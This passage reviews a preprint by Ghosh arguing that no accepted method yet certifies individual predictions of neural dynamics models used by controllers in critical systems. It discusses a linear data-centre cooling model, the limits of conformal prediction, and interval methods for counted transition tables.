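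Ghosh argues that there is still no accepted way to certify each prediction of a neural dynamics model before a controller uses it. For every proposed action, a model in a critical system should either predict the outcome within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot. Ghosh describes an older, linear model of data-centre cooling that did this. Its certified uncertainty was a few percent within the range of its training data and about 10% outside it, with a time limit of tens of seconds. That result comes from one facility and used constants measured there. Conformal prediction, which calibrates error ranges on past data, offers a guarantee for neural models, but only while new situations resemble the calibration data, and new actions can lead to situations that don't.

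Ghosh's paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and some of its citations are unfinished. It also claims that something does not exist, which is hard to prove. But the methods for learned abstractions are consistent with that claim. An average error does not bound the error of any particular prediction, and the intervals of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply to a finite table of counted transitions, not to a neural network.
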